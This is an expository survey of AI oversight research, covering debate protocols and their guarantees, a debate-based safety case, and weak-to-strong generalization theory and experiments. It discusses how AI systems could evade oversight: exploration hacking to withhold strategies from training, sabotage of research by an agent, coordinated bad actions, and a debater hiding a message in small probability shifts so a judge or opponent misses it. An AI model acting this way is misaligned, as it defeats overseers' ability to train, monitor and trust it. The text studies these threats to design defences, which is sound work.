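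Soundness requires neither stability nor provability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if both debaters know it is correct. A long mathematical proof is unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker such as Lean could handle mathematical subclaims while debate handles the rest.

The guarantee also applies only to an average over questions. Honest answers earn more in training on average, but the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She praised the formal work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

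### Choosing a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the average-case guarantee with one that holds for every question. In its protocol, Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit, and Alice loses if he is right. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with it until a person judges the last one.

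Suppose Alice says that eight of the 12 studies support the drug, but in fact at most six do. She is wrong about at least two of the eight, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has at least a 2/8 chance of picking a wrong one, which is 1/ρ. For other rules of combination, a linear program gives the best probabilities for Bob's choice, and his chance is again at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of following a lie down to a false statement that the judge can recognise. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, about 3,070 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability, and each debate uses one human judgement.

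Bob doesn't have to estimate anything or know which subclaims are false. An honest Alice always wins, and following the rules is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Training towards such a *dominant* strategy should be easier than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob's best reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways.

Bob only solves a linear program and draws at random, so an overseer could in principle do Bob's part without a second model. This makes the protocol closely related to single-prover proofs, and Li and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' robustness condition is a special case of their own limit on sensitivity. But in the single-prover protocols the overseer needs a description of the whole computation beforehand, while here Alice can invent the breakdown as the debate goes on.

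Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol for such arguments can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, finding a false part takes a number of human judgements proportional to ρ^d, even with an honest Bob's help. This number includes the judgements Bob consults as well as the judge's. The proof assumes that both can only ask for human judgements, not analyse how people arrive at them. An efficient debate still cannot establish a narrow majority, such as 50 out of 99, unless Alice finds a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion.

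### From winning debates to a safe system

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use.) They imagine an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and hands over a paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research. Their argument has four parts:

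1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong.
3. Its error rate stays low during use, because debate and training continue.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to a disaster.

The theorems about prover-estimator debate support only the second part. For the first, Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. The rewards would then level off as if training had finished. One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob, since a large drop in Alice's reward would mean that the two had not been at an equilibrium. They have no reliable detection method yet and call the lack of one a major gap.

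The second part also depends on the people who give the final judgements, or on a model trained to predict those judgements. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but the debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. Breaking an argument into subclaims can also hide an inconsistency. Alice could define a term one way in one subclaim and another way in the next, and a person who judges only one of them wouldn't notice. Cross-examination checks for this by putting questions to separate copies of a debater, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

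The fourth part limits where the argument applies. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, it takes about 20 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the agent coordinates these actions, so the argument holds only if serious sabotage would take clearly more than 20. The argument fails where a single action could do great harm. They don't think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind, but they expect research on the gaps to help.

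### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if every verdict is correct, a debater can use the debate to promote a claim that isn't being debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice, one of the debaters, can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge never examined that suggestion, and it may be false.

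Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in doubly-efficient debate, in the version where Alice states probabilities. Alice hides a yes-or-no message by shifting every probability slightly up for yes and slightly down for no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob has no grounds for a challenge, and Alice wins about as often as she would without them. But over T rounds with a shift of Δ, the amount that the transcript reveals about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the message is fully revealed.

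This is slow in the formal protocol. With K = 1, the proof covers shifts of up to 1/2,400, so revealing a single bit would take millions of rounds, ignoring constant factors. A debate in ordinary language gives Alice much more freedom, because she can choose among many true statements and many ways to phrase them.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge a persistent drift over the last W rounds. With W = 10,000, the judge can detect a steady shift 100 times smaller than it can in a single round, but it has to work out the right probability for all 10,000 rounds. The check detects only probabilities that lean in one direction, so it would not stop Alice from choosing accurate evidence about the bridge that points to maintenance.

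## Weak supervisors and stronger students

Debate helps an overseer judge work that it could not check alone. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker *teacher* labels data without such help, and the stronger model, or *student*, trains directly on those labels. The student often ends up more accurate than the teacher, although we might expect them to be about equally accurate if an overseer can guarantee only what its tests can distinguish.

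### Students that beat their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for people who supervise models more capable than themselves. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This model is the teacher.
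2. Train a large model on the teacher's labels. This model is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher gets 60%, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student no better than its teacher has recovered none of it.

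Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
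| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Two changes to training helped on some tasks. On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, so Burns and colleagues used a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one. Accuracy then kept rising with size. On the language tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Neither change closed the gap on predicting preferences, the task closest to real oversight because RLHF depends on it.

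Later experiments repeat the pattern with newer models. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small maths expert taught a stronger model using only maths problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the expert scored 51.8. The student rose from 38.9 to 54.4 with ordinary distillation and to 56.5 with the paper's method. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ordinary distillation lowered the student's score from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the expert's 26.0. The drop is too small to prove much, but we would expect it if the student picked up some of the expert's weaknesses. *Trust Functions* (2026), which trains a model to recognise which weak labels to trust, notes that students of weak teachers have persistently lagged behind models trained on correct answers.

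### What the labels leave open

Training on a weak teacher's labels does not guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the teacher, because an exact copy of the teacher would also fit the labels. The labels favour the copy, since a student that beats its teacher must disagree with some of them and so scores worse on them. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) observes that the same is true of several recent methods for training reasoning models, where the policy that best meets the objective is the weak teacher itself or a target derived from it.

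Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong, and the student disagrees with it on 10% of all the questions. Each disagreement either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the student's error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. The teacher's labels are consistent with any rate in this range, and the student's representations and training determine which one it has.

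Burns and colleagues checked how often students copied their teachers' mistakes. With ordinary training, students usually agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, at least 15% of the student's answers are copied mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy. Pretraining had apparently made the correct answers easier for them to learn than a smaller model's errors.

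An online essay, *weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares learning from a weak supervisor to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't make sense of most typos, and so learns much as they would from a corrected copy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and attributes the students' gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the teacher and student each know things the other doesn't. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can therefore reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%.

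### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which the student must improve on the teacher. It covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as predicting a molecule's solubility. Training adjusts only the student's last layer, so the student can produce any weighted sum of the features it learned in pretraining. The set V of functions it can produce is therefore *convex*, meaning any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V.

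Let f be the true answer, w the teacher's prediction and s the student's. Write d(g, h) for the average of (g − h)² over all inputs. Suppose that

- V is convex,
- V contains the truth f, and
- s is the function in V closest to w, so the student has fitted the teacher's labels as well as it can.

Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w).

The last term, d(s, w), is the *misfit* between the student and its labels. The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least this amount. The proof resembles Pythagoras' theorem:

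1. Move from s a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, to s + t(f − s). This function is in V, because V is convex and contains both s and f.
2. It cannot be closer to w than s is. Its distance from w is d(s, w) + 2t·E[(s − w)(f − s)] + t²·d(s, f), so the last two terms together are at least zero.
3. Divide them by t and let t shrink to zero. This leaves E[(s − w)(f − s)] ≥ 0.
4. Now write f − w as (s − w) + (f − s) and square it. The average is d(w, f) = d(s, w) + d(s, f) + 2E[(s − w)(f − s)]. The last term is not negative, so d(w, f) ≥ d(s, w) + d(s, f), which is the theorem.

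If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

### Which errors the student inherits

Suppose a teacher scores essays whose true score depends only on the quality of the argument. It gives long essays 0.4 too much and short ones 0.4 too little. It also adds 0.3 when the number of commas is even and subtracts 0.3 when it is odd. If half the essays are long, half have an even number of commas, and quality, length and commas are all independent, the teacher's mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The student's error depends on its features:

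| What the student can represent | Misfit | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 0.25 | 0 |
| Quality and length | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Quality, length and whether the number of commas is even | 0 | 0.25 |

The student inherits exactly the teacher's errors that it can reproduce. The student with the most features does worst, so greater capacity alone doesn't make a good student. The class of functions a student can learn has to include the truth and exclude the teacher's mistakes. Limiting a generator helped a weak discriminator in much the same way.

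Burns and colleagues had reasons to think that their students were unusually lucky in this respect. A model pretrained on human writing has learned a lot about how people make mistakes, so a human supervisor's errors may be easy for it to reproduce. Their students were less likely to have learned how small language models err. The essay on typos adds that GPT-4 might have copied a GPT-2-level teacher more easily if its pretraining data had contained a lot of that teacher's output. The pretraining data also contained human-level work on these tasks, which made the correct answers easy for the students to find. Pretraining data may not help in this way with tasks that no person can perform.

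In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain was close to the misfit. They trained a student on labels from each of eight small teachers that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student with the smallest difference between teacher error and misfit, 0.897, also had the smallest true error, 1.071. All eight students did worse than the simple inequality allows, by 0.04 to 0.17. A second theorem explains how this can happen by adding one error term for a truth slightly outside V and others for a limited number of labels. The label terms shrink only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels.

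### Other losses and other students

The theorem covers only squared error, but language models usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability they give to the right answer. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to every *Bregman divergence*. Such a divergence starts from a convex curve ψ and measures how far the curve at x lies above its tangent at y:

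D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

With ψ(x) = x², this is (x − y)². Another choice of ψ gives the KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount the student cannot affect. However, the theorem requires the student to minimise KL(student‖teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(teacher‖student).

Convexity is harder to satisfy in classification, because averaging the probabilities from two classifiers of the usual kind generally gives probabilities that no single classifier of that kind can produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average k classifiers. This adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows, and in their experiments the gain already matched the misfit well at k = 100.

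*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops both convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Its inequality holds on average over training runs and has an extra term. For squared error, this term is twice the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by the root-mean-square distance between the student's predictions and the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. The term is zero if the student has averaged out the peculiarities of its particular teacher. The paper proves that this happens in one form of linear regression once the student is large enough.

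In other cases, the extra term can cancel nearly all of the guaranteed gain. If the student's root-mean-square error is 0.4 and the student is 0.1 away from that average, the term is 0.08. With a misfit of 0.09, the guaranteed gain is only 0.01. A supervisor can't calculate the term from the labels, because the term includes the student's true error.

### How large the gain can be

Even a well-chosen student can improve on its teacher only so much if it starts with no knowledge of the task. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The teacher has few neurons and fits the target function as well as its size allows. The student has many more neurons, starts at zero and trains on the teacher's predictions. If the target function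 has a mean square of 1 and the teacher's error is L, the student's error is at least ¾L², which is 0.0075 when L = 0.1.

A small example shows where the square comes from. Suppose the teacher has a single feature, which mixes the truth with an irrelevant pattern in the ratio 3 to 1. The two are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. The teacher's best fit is 0.9 times the truth plus 0.3 times the pattern, so its error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. The student can learn the two parts of this fit separately, and it learns the truth part 100 times faster. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−t) of the truth part and 1 − exp(−t/100) of the pattern part.

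| Training time | Student's error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| No limit | 0.100 |

When training stops at the best moment, the student has learned almost all of the truth in the labels and very little of the pattern. Its error is about 0.01, the square of the teacher's. It can't do much better, because the labels contain only 90% of the truth and the student has no other source for the remaining 10%. A chain of such students has a similar limit, because each one can only shrink the signal in its labels. A pretrained student may already contain the truth, so the bound does not apply to the language models that Burns and colleagues tested.

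*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) shows that such networks can attain the quadratic improvement when the true function is a single wave-like pattern on a sphere. For example, with 100-dimensional data, a linear pattern and a teacher with 10,000 neurons, the teacher's error is on the order of 1/100 and the student's is on the order of 1/10,000. The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and simulations agree closely with the formulas. When the true function combines several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the improvement can be smaller.

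### When to stop and how many labels to use

Without early stopping, the student in these networks ends up reproducing the teacher. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in language models. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the labels. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. But finding that moment requires correct answers. When they chose the stopping point using the teacher's labels instead, they got only about a third of the benefit.

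Early stopping is one of several ways to keep the student from learning the teacher's errors. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* studies students whose training penalises large weights, and finds that their error can fall faster with scale than the teacher's. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that in linear regression the student filters the teacher's predictions, damping the noise and keeping the main signal.

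A shortage of labels can have the same effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a teacher and a student the same features and the same training rule, with no early stopping and no penalty. The student can still outperform the teacher if it has the right number of labels. With too few, it learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise. They cite a large study of distillation in language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

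More labels do no harm when something else already prevents the student from copying the teacher's errors. Suppose a student can follow only a certain rule or its exact opposite, and the teacher's labels agree with the rule 51% of the time, with independent mistakes. Given 10,000 labels, a student that chooses whichever rule matches more of them has about a 98% chance of choosing the right one, and then never makes a mistake. If the teacher's labels agreed with the rule only 49% of the time, the student would nearly always be wrong. Wu and Sahai (2024) prove a similar result for classifiers whose teacher is barely better than random guessing. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns the task almost perfectly or also ends up guessing.

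### When the student fails to improve

A student can learn a skill its teacher lacks, but only if the labels carry some information about it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses this for simple image classifiers. In the paper's illustration, a dog's face is easy to learn and its tail is hard. The teacher can use only the easy signals, so it guesses at random when an image contains only hard ones. The student can learn both kinds.

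Suppose 40% of images show only faces, 40% show faces and tails, and 20% show only tails. The teacher recognises faces but not tails, so it labels the first 80% correctly and guesses right on half of the rest, for 90% accuracy overall. Five out of six images with tails have correct labels, because most of them also show faces. A student can therefore learn what tails mean and correct the teacher on images that show only tails. If no images showed both, the labels for tails would be random and the student could learn nothing from them.

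Oh and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero error on new images while still disagreeing with many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training the student further until it fitted every label raised its error back to near the teacher's. With less data, a student that fits every label may still do well, or the errors it memorises may ruin its performance, depending on how much data it has.

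The student's examples also have to resemble the teacher's. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of cows, usually pictured in pastures, and camels, usually pictured in deserts. A teacher may learn to rely on the background to tell them apart. In their model, if images with unusual backgrounds make up the same share of the teacher's and the student's data, the student always improves on the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows, so a difference of 20 percentage points counts four times as much as one of 10.

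As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. This improved results across ten pairs of models and doesn't require anyone to mark which images are unusual. But the method again relies on the student, because it assumes that the student's confidence is a good guide to which labels are right.

### Choosing a supervisor and checking the student

If students inherit only some of their supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. Suppose one supervisor's only error is to score long essays 0.2 points too high and short ones 0.2 points too low. A second supervisor's only error is to add or subtract one point depending on the number of commas. Their mean squared errors are 0.04 and 1. A student that can represent length but not commas inherits all of the first supervisor's error and none of the second's.

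*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) makes the general point that a supervisor's average error does not determine its student's. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data is always enough to determine whether a student will improve on its supervisor.

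Their proof uses three independent quantities, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The teacher predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and the misfit is 1. The truth is one of two functions:

| Truth | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

The inputs, labels, student and misfit are the same in both cases, but training on the labels hurts in one and helps in the other. The misfit theorem would guarantee a gain of at least 1, but it doesn't apply because the truth depends on v, which the student cannot represent. A supervisor with no correct answers can't detect this dependence.

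Charikar and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their experiments. When they swapped the two networks, so that the teacher had the better representation, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than the teacher, not how much better. With little pretraining data, the smaller network learned the better representation, so calling the larger one "strong" would have been a mistake. Measuring only how far the student departs from the supervisor's labels would not show whether the student had improved on the supervisor or done worse.

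A weak supervisor can therefore expect the student to improve on it only by assuming that the student can represent the truth, at least approximately, and that the student's features or training will keep it from learning many of the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor can't confirm either assumption from its labels, but a few correct answers may help a lot. In Li and Cai's example, one is enough to tell the two possible truths apart, because they differ on every input. More generally, Li and Cai show that the number of correct answers needed to choose among supervisors depends on how much uncertainty the available information leaves, not on the size of the student's representation.

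For yes-or-no questions, the supervisor can focus on cases where it disagrees with the student, since exactly one of them is right. If an expert settles 20 such cases, chosen at random, and the student is right in 15, that is good evidence that the student is more accurate on questions of that kind. If the two were equally likely to be right, the student would do at least this well only about 2% of the time. This evidence doesn't cover harder questions that the expert can't settle, where the student might copy the supervisor's mistakes or make new ones. Correct answers to those would have to come from another method, such as a debate whose own assumptions hold.
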